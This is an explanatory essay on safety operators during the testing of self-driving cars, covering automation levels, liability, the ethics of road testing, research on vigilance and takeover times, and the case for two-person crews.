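# Safety Operators and Public Expectations in the Transition to Self-Driving Cars

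## Who is responsible for driving while the technology is unfinished

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that can do the whole task of driving, from steering and braking to watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Most of these systems work only under stated conditions, such as in one city or in fair weather. Developers have spent years testing them in public traffic, usually with a person behind the wheel to catch mistakes. The interim period consists of the years when cars drive themselves much of the time but still need that person.

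Who is driving during the interim period depends on the car, and three quite different arrangements can look the same from the pavement.

In a test car, the automated driving system drives while a paid employee, the safety operator, sits in the driver's seat, watches the road the whole time and takes over when the system makes a mistake. The job is also called safety driver, test driver or mission specialist. California requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take control immediately, according to Stanford CIS (2021), a centre at Stanford Law School. Some developers put a second operator in the passenger seat. Responsibility for a crash is less clear. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) describes a case in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Although the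 employer builds the system and sets the operator's working conditions, prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, and did not charge Uber.

On a good road, a private car with driver assistance can behave almost exactly like a self-driving car. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the owner must watch the road throughout and respond to any failure, sometimes without warning. The owner also receives any traffic ticket. Wisconsin DOT's *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a public Q&A page, attributes a crash that follows a feature's failure to the driver who switched the feature on.

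In a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, nobody aboard has any duty. The system monitors the road, and if something breaks, it must bring the car to a safe stop without help. Remote staff can assist in other situations. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard for the field, describes a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Companies differ on how much remote staff can do. According to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can’t quit humans*, a Financial Times column of July 2025, Baidu's robotaxis in China launched with remote operators who could take control, while Waymo's staff only advise and the car continues to drive itself.

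The company behind a robotaxi is the obvious party to hold responsible for it. Waymo told the columnist that it would be responsible for any liability the law imposed on it, which commits it to little beyond its legal obligations. Traffic law took time to adapt to cars without drivers. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that police in San Bruno, California, once stopped a driverless car after an illegal U-turn but issued no citation because the car had no human driver. Since 1 July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state will also penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles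 block first responders* (2026).

### What the levels of automation settle

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how the work is divided between person and machine. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, which covers the driver assistance described above, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches for hazards and responds to them. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must respond when the system signals them to take over. The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system also handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights, and anyone inside is a passenger.

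The standard's name for the conditions is the operational design domain: the places, hours, weather and types of road for which the maker designed the system. One of its examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Such a vehicle can be Level 4. The level therefore conveys nothing about how much of the world a car can handle, and the standard rejects the phrase "fully automated" for a robotaxi that stays within one city centre. (Level 5 is the one without such limits.)

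Under the standard, a car designed for Level 4 is classified as Level 4 even during tests, when an operator must supervise it and intervene when needed. The operator therefore does much the same job as the owner of a Level 2 car.

A system's automation level affects how regulators oversee its testing. Wisconsin DOT notes that Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, was a Level 2 system. William Widen and Philip Koopman disputed this in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). They argued that owners who tried the unfinished "beta" version were testing a Level 4 system, and that regulators should oversee them as they oversee professional testers. A statement by Tesla's chief executive lends this argument some support. Stanford CIS quotes him explaining that Tesla ran a public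 beta because it could not test every hardware configuration in-house.

SAE International describes its levels of driving automation as technical rather than legal. They define the role a person should play, regardless of what the person actually does. Under this definition, a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still responsible for responding to a takeover request.

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, started by either the operator or the system. A takeover is a person's resumption of control, with or without a prompt from the car. California long required companies to file annual disengagement reports, which Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, described as accounts of when the technology failed and a human had to step in. The totals are poor evidence of safety because a cautious operator who takes over early adds to the count, while one who misses a hazard may not.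 Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars who has advised companies in the field, rated disengagements a very low-value metric in the discussion under *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a May 2018 essay on his site, Brad Ideas. He favored counting only interventions that may have prevented a collision.

In late 2026 driverless services, supervised tests and driver assistance exist side by side, and progress from one to the next can be reversed. Aurora announced a commercial driverless truck service in Texas in May 2025. A few weeks later it moved an observer into the front seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora insisted that safety did not require it, according to The Irish Times. In November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state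 freeways*). The interim period therefore has no common end date. It ends for one company in one place, perhaps on one class of road, and a regulator can reverse that change.

### Why developers test in traffic

Developers begin on closed tracks, but Templeton observes that they soon reach the limits of what a track can offer. He considers two substitutes for the road, shadow driving and simulation. In shadow driving, a person drives a car that carries the full set of sensors, and engineers later feed the recording to the software to see where it would have acted differently. Once the software chooses a different path, however, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. A simulator can continue the scene, but Templeton thought it close to impossible to simulate radar or lidar (laser ranging) faithfully. He made that argument in 2018, and it is the part of his case most likely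 to be out of date. His other reason, which has aged less, is that nobody will trust a car with an empty driver's seat until it has a good record on real roads, and only supervised driving can begin that record.

Michael DeKort, a former systems engineer at Lockheed Martin, objected in a comment on the same essay that companies cannot rehearse dangerous situations in traffic without causing crashes. He wanted simulation to do at least 99.99% of the work. Templeton replied that simulation was useful but far from adequate.

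California requires manufacturers to test self-driving vehicles on the road, first with a safety operator and then without one, before applying to deploy them. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) gives the minimum for each testing phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Those distances are long enough to reveal faults but far too short to prove a vehicle safe. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) puts the American death rate for 2022 at 1.35 per 100 million miles, or one death in about 74 million miles, which is about 1,500 times the light-vehicle minimum. It also cites a RAND study which found that comparing death rates would take hundreds of millions of miles.

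### The learner driver and the guinea pig

Templeton justifies the risk to other road users by comparing the self-driving car to a learner driver. Society lets an unskilled teenager drive in traffic beside an adult, who in a driving-school car often has a brake pedal too. The teenager starts in a parking lot but soon has nothing more to learn there. Other road users then bear some risk, because there is no other way to train a competent driver. In a self-driving car, the safety operator takes the instructor's role. The public arguably gets more in return for this risk, because a software fix improves every car in the fleet, while a lesson improves only one teenager.

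Templeton admits that the comparison between test cars and learner drivers is imperfect. Developers have billions to spend, so they could afford a safer method if one existed. People start out with much better perception and judgement than the software does. Supervising a test car also takes far longer than teaching a teenager, and it becomes harder to stay alert as the car makes fewer mistakes. One of his readers argued that learners need a permit, hours of instruction and two tests, so if test cars resemble learners, the state should regulate them too.

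InsideEVs, a news site, extended the argument to owners who try Tesla's beta software. It fits them poorly because the owner takes the instructor's role, yet Millar and Heppner point to evidence that these owners have had no formal training in operating the system.

Critics also object to how testing treats other road users. Bryan Reimer, who studies vehicle automation at MIT, told Consumer Reports that an owner may be somewhat aware of the added risk, but nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians do not know they are near a test vehicle and have not consented. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog wrote in *How Dangerous Is It Testing Autonomous Vehicles In The Real World?* (2018) that developers treat public highways as private laboratories and people as guinea pigs.

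Millar and Heppner give the fullest version of the objection, which they draw from medical ethics. They observe that even in the worst of the pandemic, it would have been grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine before testing its safety. They want testers of risky machines to seek more robust informed consent, keep existing safeguards switched on during the test, and report harms fully enough that outsiders can judge whether it should stop, but they do not ask for randomised trials. Consent is the hardest of these demands to apply on public roads, because a pedestrian cannot refuse a passing car the way a patient can refuse a drug.

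Templeton concedes that test cars put the public at risk, but he writes that what matters is how much. He treats the car and the operator as a single system. If the car needs help once every *D* miles and the operator misses a fraction *m* of those occasions, a failure gets past both of them once every *D*/*m* miles. He mentions reported values of *D* of 13 miles for Uber and 80,000 for Google. With an operator who misses one occasion in 1,000, there would be an uncaught failure every 13,000 miles for Uber and every 80 million for Google. Not every uncaught failure ends in a crash. By Templeton's figures, human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles and one fatality per 80 million. He argues that if the car and operator together do as well as that, the test is no more dangerous than pizza delivery, a risk people accept.

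The division assumes a fixed miss rate, *m*, but Templeton himself expects operators to grow complacent as the car improves. If the operator of the better car misses one occasion in 100, the 80 million miles fall to 8 million. He suspects there may be a "valley of danger", where a car is good enough to make even professional operators complacent but not good enough to drive without them.

Some critics would reject the arithmetic even if *m* were reliable. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes someone who co-wrote a book on driving intelligence and doubts that statistics about human drivers can settle the matter, since so many deaths in a drug trial would surely have halted it. But ordinary traffic also imposes risk on people who never agreed to it, so lack of consent alone does not make a road test wrong. Templeton's reply is stronger on that point, though it holds only for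 a company that has measured how often its operators miss something, and outsiders can check it only if the company publishes the figure. His position is therefore rather close to Millar and Heppner's demand for reporting.

### Two gaps

Until the technology is finished, safety therefore depends on a person paying attention when the car makes a mistake, perhaps after weeks of faultless driving. Paid operators and private owners both tend to pay less attention the longer nothing happens.

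There is also a gap between what the public believes the cars can do and what they can actually do. SAE International has tried to narrow it through terminology, advising against terms such as "self-driving" and "autonomous", but with limited success. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between the clarity that the SAE levels offer and what users, manufacturers and policymakers understand by them. Wisconsin DOT still finds it worth stating that no Tesla drives itself.

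In a private car, the two gaps make each other worse. An owner who thinks the car drives itself sees little reason to watch it, and every uneventful trip seems to confirm the belief. A safety operator faces the same temptation to stop watching, but may have training, an employer who checks that they are paying attention, and a colleague in the next seat.

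## Why people watch a reliable machine badly

A safety operator does not steer and, for most of the day, has nothing to correct. The operator must still stay ready for an event that almost never happens, which makes the job harder than driving in one respect, even though it looks easier. It tends to get harder still as the software improves.

### One intervention, step by step

Suppose a test car is travelling at 40 miles per hour towards a truck stopped in its lane, and the software has not detected the truck. The operator has to see the truck, realise that the car will not respond to it, choose between braking and steering, and move a foot or both hands. The brakes or tyres then take time to slow or turn the car.

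An ordinary driver goes through most of this too, but never has to judge whether the car is about to brake on its own. The operator has watched the car stop for hundreds of vehicles. If it fails to stop for the next one, the only sign is that it doesn't start braking, and nobody can see that until the usual moment for braking has passed. An operator who takes over sooner will often interrupt a car that was about to brake correctly.

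An operator who waits to see whether the car will brake has little room to spare, as some invented but realistic numbers show. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 59 feet a second. Suppose it normally starts braking 200 feet from an obstacle. If the operator waits one second past that point to be sure it isn't braking, and needs another second to get a foot on the pedal, about 83 feet are left. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 67 feet. If the operator hesitates for another half-second, the car hits the obstacle at about 18 miles per hour.

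People may therefore look at a hazard without acting on it. On a test track, researchers put people in a Level 3 car that braked or steered to avoid a box in its lane. Most glanced at the box but did not intervene or get ready to. The few who intervened did so safely. The others were right not to, since the car avoided the box and a Level 3 user has no duty to watch. But a person who has learned to look and wait will also do so when the car fails to brake.

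*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on driver assistance, illustrates how that habit forms. If a car stops at only half the stop signs it meets, its driver will be ready to brake at every one, and may well switch the feature off. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, the driver is very unlikely to be ready to brake at the next. The essay adds that people who rely heavily on automation also get out of practice at driving, so they may intervene clumsily as well as late.

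### Tired attention and misplaced trust

Psychologists distinguish two reasons why a watcher misses things. They often occur together, but they have different remedies.

The older finding, called the vigilance decrement, is that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, published the classic experiments in 1948, after the wartime air force had found that radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. After the first half hour they caught fewer of the jumps, even though they had no other work to distract them and no machine to trust.

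Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch that system's failures. They missed far more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They caught nearly all of them when watching the gauges was their only job. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

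The vigilance decrement depends mainly on how long someone has been watching without a break, and it affects even people who are trying hard. An operator who stares at the road for an hour and still fails to register a pedestrian may have suffered one. Complacency depends on how the machine has performed in the past, so it can be present in the first minute of a shift. An operator who glances at a phone because the car has gone six months without a fault is complacent. Rest may restore tired attention, but it does not remove complacency built up over those months.

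### Greenlee's simulator experiments

Eric Greenlee, a psychologist at Texas Tech University, tested whether the vigilance decrement occurs in automated cars. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) describes a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car, during which participants watched for hazards on the road. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed. In Inside Science's *Caution* (2018), Greenlee said participants detected about 80 percent of the hazards at the beginning and only 50 percent by the end. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) understated this drop as 30 percent fewer hazards. A drop from 80 to 50 percent is 30 percentage points, or nearly 38 percent fewer hazards.

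The participants reported a heavy workload and distress during the drive, and found it hard to stay engaged. There are two rival explanations for the decline in attention. One, underload, is that people have so little to do that their minds wander. The other, overload, is that sustained watching uses up attention faster than they can restore it. Whether operators need more to do or less depends on which explanation is right.

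The same three researchers tested the two accounts in a second experiment, which Rice University publicised in *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). They recruited 60 licensed drivers, mostly students aged about 20, who took part for course credit. Participants handed over their phones and watches, and nobody told them how long the drive would last. Each sat in a driving seat before three monitors while the simulated car drove itself at 60 miles per hour down the centre of a straight rural lane in fog. Another car stood at each junction. Most of these cars had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out 15 inches into the lane. Participants had to press a button on the wheel when they saw one. The simulated system could not detect these cars, so only the participant could catch them.

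Greenlee's group gave four sets of 15 people different versions of the task. Cars appeared every two seconds or every four, and they either alternated between left and right or came from a random side. After four minutes of practice with feedback, everyone did the task for 40 minutes without it.

Detection fell again, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second. People also did worse when cars came faster and when they could not predict the side. Having more to look at made them worse, whereas it should have helped if they were bored, and the researchers concluded that the drivers were overloaded. Detection declined most in the hardest condition, by 20% from the first ten minutes to the last, against 6% in the easiest. But the difference in decline between the conditions was not statistically significant, perhaps because 15 people per group is too few. The experiment therefore shows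 that a busier scene makes monitoring harder, but gives weaker support to the claim that overload causes the decline over time.

Another possible flaw was that one car in ten was dangerous during practice, so participants may have started the long drive pressing the button too readily and then settled down. False alarms did fall along with correct detections, so the researchers calculated sensitivity, which measures how well someone tells dangerous cars from safe ones regardless of how willing they are to press. Sensitivity fell too, so the change in willingness does not fully explain the drop in correct detections.

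Drivers rated their workload and stress about the same in the easy and hard conditions, although their performance differed. This minor result is worrying because it suggests that drivers may not notice when the task has become too much for them, which is a reason to doubt an operator's own judgement of whether to carry on.

It is less certain how far this applies to a real test car. In Greenlee's experiments, each parked car was visible for about a third of a second, whereas a real obstacle stays in view and grows larger. Failures were also much more frequent than on real roads. At 60 miles per hour, participants met a dangerous car every 0.6 to 1.25 miles, while one analysis of a partially automated car on real roads found that it needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. The experiments therefore measured the effect of time spent watching, but largely left out the effect of rarity.

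Rarity itself makes hazards easier to miss. In an experiment with short dashboard-camera clips, observers missed hazards more than twice as often when 4% of the clips contained one as when half did. The miss rate rose further as the share of clips with hazards fell to 1%, and briefing the observers beforehand did not solve the problem.

The decline also seems to be worse for a supervisor than for a driver. The same team found this when they later compared the two in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024). Visual Expert, a human-factors site, calls it a nearly universal finding that supervisors respond more slowly the longer the car has been driving itself.

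### How a better car can be more dangerous

If *F* is the number of failures per mile that need a human, and *m* is the probability that the human misses one, then

uncaught failures per mile = *F* × *m*

Templeton's defence of road testing used the same calculation with *m* fixed. The made-up figures below illustrate what happens when *m* also changes.

| Maturity of the software | Failures needing a human | Share the operator misses | Uncaught failures |
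|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 per 10 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Middling | 1 per 1,000 miles | 2 in 100 | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| Late | 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |

Between the early and middling cars, the software becomes 100 times more reliable, but the operator becomes 200 times as likely to miss a failure, so the risk doubles. Better software makes the test safer only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the operator's chance of missing a failure rises. Between the middling and late cars, the failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000 and the chance of a miss rises by a factor of 25, so the risk drops to a fortieth.

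Better software eventually outweighs the operator's declining attention because *m* cannot exceed 1. With nobody watching, the late car would have one uncaught failure per million miles, which is half the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers by Templeton's figures. The middling car would have one every 1,000 miles without an operator, so it depends almost entirely on a person who is becoming less attentive because of the car's good record.

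*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beth Osyk, makes this case in more detail. It divides the formula's *m* into two parts: the operator may not react in time, or may react in time but do the wrong thing. An operator of immature software is more likely to be alert, so the main dangers are a poor response and, eventually, fatigue. With better software, the danger shifts towards the operator not reacting at all.

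They describe five stages. In the first, the car tries to leave the road every few seconds and should not be on a public road. In the second, it fails moderately often, which keeps its supervisor alert. The third stage, when it fails infrequently, is the most dangerous, and they call it the valley of degraded supervision. In the fourth, failures are so rare, and the car detects so many of them itself, that even a rather disengaged supervisor can cope. In the fifth, the car is believed to essentially never fail, and the supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong.

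Koopman and Osyk drew their curves from hypothetical data, so they show that such a valley can exist, but not where it lies or how deep it is. With a high enough standard of supervision, the car and operator together stay acceptably safe throughout. A developer who claims to meet that standard should be able to show it. According to Koopman and Osyk's abstract, a credible safety case has to show that the supervisor is alert and able to respond in time, that the supervisor manages failures adequately, and that the pattern of failures suits a human supervisor. The last condition means that a lower failure rate is not automatically better.

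They argue that a company should tighten supervision as its software goes from immature to moderately mature, even though the company will be tempted to relax it as the car improves. The company can reduce supervision only when the car on its own is nearly as safe as an ordinary driver.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains why the operators' miss rate, *m*, changes with the software. Better software probably makes operators less aware of their surroundings, so they detect fewer dangerous situations. It also makes them trust the car more, so when they do see something odd, they are slower to believe they need to intervene. Updates that fix obvious mistakes also leave behind obscure ones, which may be missed even by operators who reliably caught the obvious ones. A developer therefore cannot measure the miss rate once and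 apply it to later versions of the software.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that some updates make the software worse, even if it has a record of improvement. This is especially dangerous when operators are complacent, because the failure rate can jump overnight while their habits take longer to change. In the invented example, suppose a faulty update returns the late car to one failure per 1,000 miles. An operator who still misses half of the failures will let one through every 2,000 miles, which is 25 times the rate for the middling car.

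### Failures with and without a warning

In the failures discussed so far, the car does the wrong thing without giving any signal. Some systems can detect a problem and issue a takeover request, usually a sound, a light or a vibration. This spares the person the hardest part of the intervention, which is realizing that they need to take over.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on how long drivers take to resume control. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average across 520 reported means was 2.72 seconds. A car at 60 miles per hour covers about 240 feet in that time. The individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown,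 so they had no reason to hurry.

The time available was among the strongest influences on how quickly people responded. People with more time respond more slowly because they check mirrors and settle into position before acting. The average response took 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. The comparisons below come from experiments that tested both conditions, so they are better evidence of cause than differences between laboratories.

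| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Takeover request, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Request by sound, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
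| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer experiments. The large delay from holding something is consistent with other work by Zhang's group, which found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the signal, so holding a phone delays the response even when its user hears the alarm at once.

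Zhang and colleagues' average takeover times make people look better than they were, because participants sometimes did not react at all, and these worst failures had no time to include in the mean. Crashes come from the slowest reactions. The mean gives some indication of these, because conditions with a longer mean also had a wider spread, but Zhang and colleagues warn against using the averages to estimate crash risk or to set a safe warning time. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five used a real car.

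Within the same experiment, people took over faster when they received a request. Raw averages across experiments misleadingly show the opposite, at 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without. Experiments without requests tend to involve Level 2 systems, whose users are already supposed to be watching the road, while those with requests often give people something else to do.

A driver's quick first touch of the controls is poor evidence of a good takeover. Many experimenters measure takeover time up to the moment the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and swerving, more wandering in the lane, and a moderate increase in crash rates. This does not mean that people would be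 safer if they reacted later, since an emergency forces a quick reaction and also makes a crash more likely.

The two reviews disagree about traffic and urgency. The review of 51 studies links heavier traffic with shorter takeover times and urgent requests with longer ones, while Zhang and colleagues found roughly the reverse for both. Part of the conflict may come from definitions, because an urgent-sounding request is different from an urgent situation. Both reviews found that people take over faster when they receive a request and more slowly when they have more time. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) presents a statistical model built from 753 simulated takeovers and checked against 729 others. In that model, the time available, traffic and repetition also have large effects, while the driver's age and other tasks matter much less.

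None of this helps when the car does not detect a failure. Suppose a car announces 900 of 1,000 failures, and its operator misses 1% of the announced failures and half of the others. The operator would miss 9 announced failures and 50 unannounced ones. A louder alarm could reduce only the 9. An operator who has come to rely on the alarm may also watch less closely for the failures it does not announce.

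### What people can watch well

Some researchers doubt that the classic vigilance experiments reveal much about driving. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the tasks that produced the well-known vigilance decrement and those used in published driving experiments. They also found major differences between simulator and on-road studies. An earlier experiment, in which observers moved through a fairly realistic three-dimensional scene, found no decline over time. Greenlee's group cites this experiment but replies that detection fell in their own study, where the scenes also moved. A pilot study at Old Dominion University found no decrement in either manual or automated driving, but nine participants and 20 minutes of driving are too little to settle the question.

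Evidence from real roads is harder to gather, partly because researchers must measure vigilance in traffic without creating hazards. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues gave drivers of four partially automated cars a separate detection task to measure their vigilance, but noted that the task's accuracy in such cars was still unproven.

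*Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* suggests that looking away does less lasting harm than people fear. Participants sat in a stationary car and did visual tasks of various lengths before a road scene appeared in front of them. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often they detected a hazard. This is encouraging for systems that direct a driver's eyes to a danger, but less so when a system fails silently and nothing prompts the operator to look up, as in the 2018 Tempe crash, when the operator was looking down shortly before the impact.

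People do well when failures are frequent enough to expect. They also do better when they know roughly where to look. In Greenlee's second experiment, the group with fewer cars and predictable sides lost only 6% over 40 minutes. People were one second faster on a second takeover, and being able to anticipate a request saved about half a second. A developer can therefore send operators to test a known weakness at a known junction, or let them rehearse takeovers on a track. But much of the reason for testing on the road is to find unexpected failures, which these methods cannot make predictable.

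Paid operators may also do better than students earning course credit. They are trained, they could lose their jobs, and they know a real pedestrian may be in front of the car. But research has found that experts become complacent too, which is a reason not to count on operators doing better.

Forty-minute experiments cannot show how someone performs in the sixth hour of a shift, but they do suggest that the first problem arises long before the shift ends. Greenlee's group proposes rest breaks. Michael Nees, a psychologist at Lafayette College, suggested to Inside Science that the car could occasionally hand back manual control to keep its driver engaged. Most of the loss in the second experiment came after only ten minutes, so a break every two hours might relieve fatigue but would come much too late to prevent that early drop.

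## What a second operator adds, and when two watchers are no better than one

Besides giving an operator rest breaks, developers can respond to failing attention by putting a second employee in the test car, as most were doing by 2018.

The two people normally have different jobs. The safety operator sits behind the wheel with hands close to it and a foot near the brake, and watches the road. The second operator usually sits in the passenger seat with a laptop that shows what the system has detected and how it is performing. This person records anything odd and speaks up when the display doesn't match the road.

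Speaking up can give the driver time that a lone operator does not have. In the earlier example of a stopped truck that the software has not detected, an operator who waited to see whether the car would brake had only about 83 feet left. A second operator may notice the problem sooner, because the truck is visible through the windscreen but missing from the laptop. Suppose they notice at 300 feet, with the car again travelling at 40 miles per hour, and call out at once. If the driver needs one second to understand the warning and another to reach the brake pedal, about 183 feet are left.

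The second operator has to be looking at the right time, though, and won't be while typing a note about the last junction. The laptop is also little help when the system has detected the truck but responds badly.

### Crews in 2018 and since

For *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber*, Jalopnik contacted all 52 companies that held a California permit to test self-driving cars, days after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018. Claims Journal described several developers' crews the same week.

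| Company | People aboard | Work of the second operator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argo AI, with Ford | Two | Followed the system's performance on a laptop | Jalopnik |
| Toyota | Two | Watched a display of what the car detected and talked constantly with the driver | Jalopnik |
| Nissan | Two | Monitored and operated the system from the passenger or rear seat | Jalopnik |
| Zoox | Two | Monitored code | Claims Journal |
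| Waymo | One with validated hardware and software, otherwise two | Served as another test driver | Jalopnik |
| Uber | One in the Tempe car | None | Both |

Jalopnik's headline exaggerates how unusual Uber was, since Waymo also used lone operators. The article quotes only Waymo, Ford, Toyota and Nissan and gives no count of the replies, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. But Claims Journal also reported that most companies used two people, and quoted Richard Wallace of the Center for Automotive Research, who said two or even three were common for "more hardcore testing".

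Waymo had adopted its single-operator policy in 2015, six years and a million miles into its programme. It still used two people whenever the hardware, software, driver, city or type of road was new, which is a sensible precaution against a software update that makes a car worse. Once the software is validated, however, the policy removes one operator just as the car becomes reliable enough to make the other complacent. Koopman and Osyk warn against the temptation to do this.

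Part of the industry covered by that survey has since disappeared. Argo AI closed in 2022, and Uber, which had used two operators before it switched to one, sold its self-driving unit to Aurora. No comparable survey seems to exist for 2025 or 2026, so recent evidence comes from individual cases, and two prominent ones involve one employee per vehicle. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor rode in the passenger seat and nobody sat behind the wheel. Aurora put one observer in the front seat of its trucks. Both companies were close to driverless operation, so these cases do not show whether developers still use pairs to test immature software.

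Research teams have tried other seating arrangements. In *AutoExp* (2023), a French experiment in a campus car park, participants sat in the driver's seat of a robotised Renault Zoe while it drove itself. The safety driver sat beside them with an interface for taking control, and an experimenter in the back started and ended each run. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) describes a car with a backup driver in front and, in the rear, a supervisor who monitored the perception and control systems and had an emergency stop.

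### What the second person is for

The most dependable benefit of a second operator is that the driver has less to do. Operators in 2018 had to give engineers written and spoken feedback and complete daily reports, according to Claims Journal's account of the job listings. A lone operator must report from memory, dictate while driving, or look away from the road to type. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device delays a takeover by more than a second on average, so handing the laptop to someone else should help the driver take over faster. This holds even if the second operator never looks at the road. The records are also better, because the person writing them can give them full attention.

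Having a second operator watch the road is less certain to help. *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun*, a study of why people dislike being passengers, observes that a front-seat passenger has a clear view of the traffic from a slightly different angle than the driver's. The passenger may therefore see a cyclist whom a windscreen pillar hides from the driver. But the passenger cannot easily tell what the driver has noticed, which *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort* gives as one reason passengers in ordinary cars feel uneasy. In a test car, the second operator has to guess whether the driver has missed a hazard or has seen it and is waiting for the car to respond. The second operator could avoid guessing by calling out every hazard, but a driver who hears 200 needless warnings a day may stop listening.

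A colleague can also remind the driver to do the job. It is harder to watch a video on a phone when someone in the next seat can see the screen. But this depends on the colleague being willing to object, and objecting may be awkward for two people who share a car every day.

Cost is the obvious argument against a second operator. Claims Journal found a staffing agency that worked with Waymo offering $20 an hour in 2018. If a test car averages 20 miles per hour, an invented but plausible figure for city driving, another employee at that wage adds a dollar a mile. That is $50,000 over California's 50,000-mile minimum for a testing phase, a trivial amount for a car developer, but $10 million over 10 million miles. Using two operators per car also halves the number of cars a company can run at once, so 60 trained operators can staff only 30 cars instead of 60.

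*A hybrid of regularization method and generalized path analysis*, a study of crashes in which a car leaves the road, cites research showing that conversation with passengers can also distract drivers. The risk seems to depend heavily on age. In *Identifying Interactive Factors That May Increase Crash Risk between Young Drivers*, a review of crashes between young drivers and trucks, one passenger of the same age multiplies a young driver's risk of collision by 2.5, while drivers over 25 have no apparent increase. These findings concern people driving by hand. An operator with nothing to do may be more tempted to chat, or conversation may keep them more alert.

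The most serious limitation is that the second operator often cannot stop the car. A warning works only if the driver hears it, understands it and acts, so it fails when the driver has fallen asleep or freezes. In the French and Spanish research cars, the person away from the steering wheel could take control or trigger a stop.

### When both people miss the same thing

Engineers duplicate important parts so that one can fail without causing an accident. Human redundancy similarly assigns two or more people the same watching task. If two operators each miss 10% of the car's failures, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of failures (10% of 10%) will get past both. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives a similar example in which one inspector finds 70% of defects, two find 91%, and three find 97.3%.

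In general, the calculation is

share of failures that both miss = *p*₁ × P(second person misses, given that the first has missed)

where *p*₁ is the share that the first person misses. If the misses are unrelated, the other term is simply the second person's ordinary miss rate. If the second person misses everything that the first one misses, it equals 1, and the pair is no better than the first person alone.

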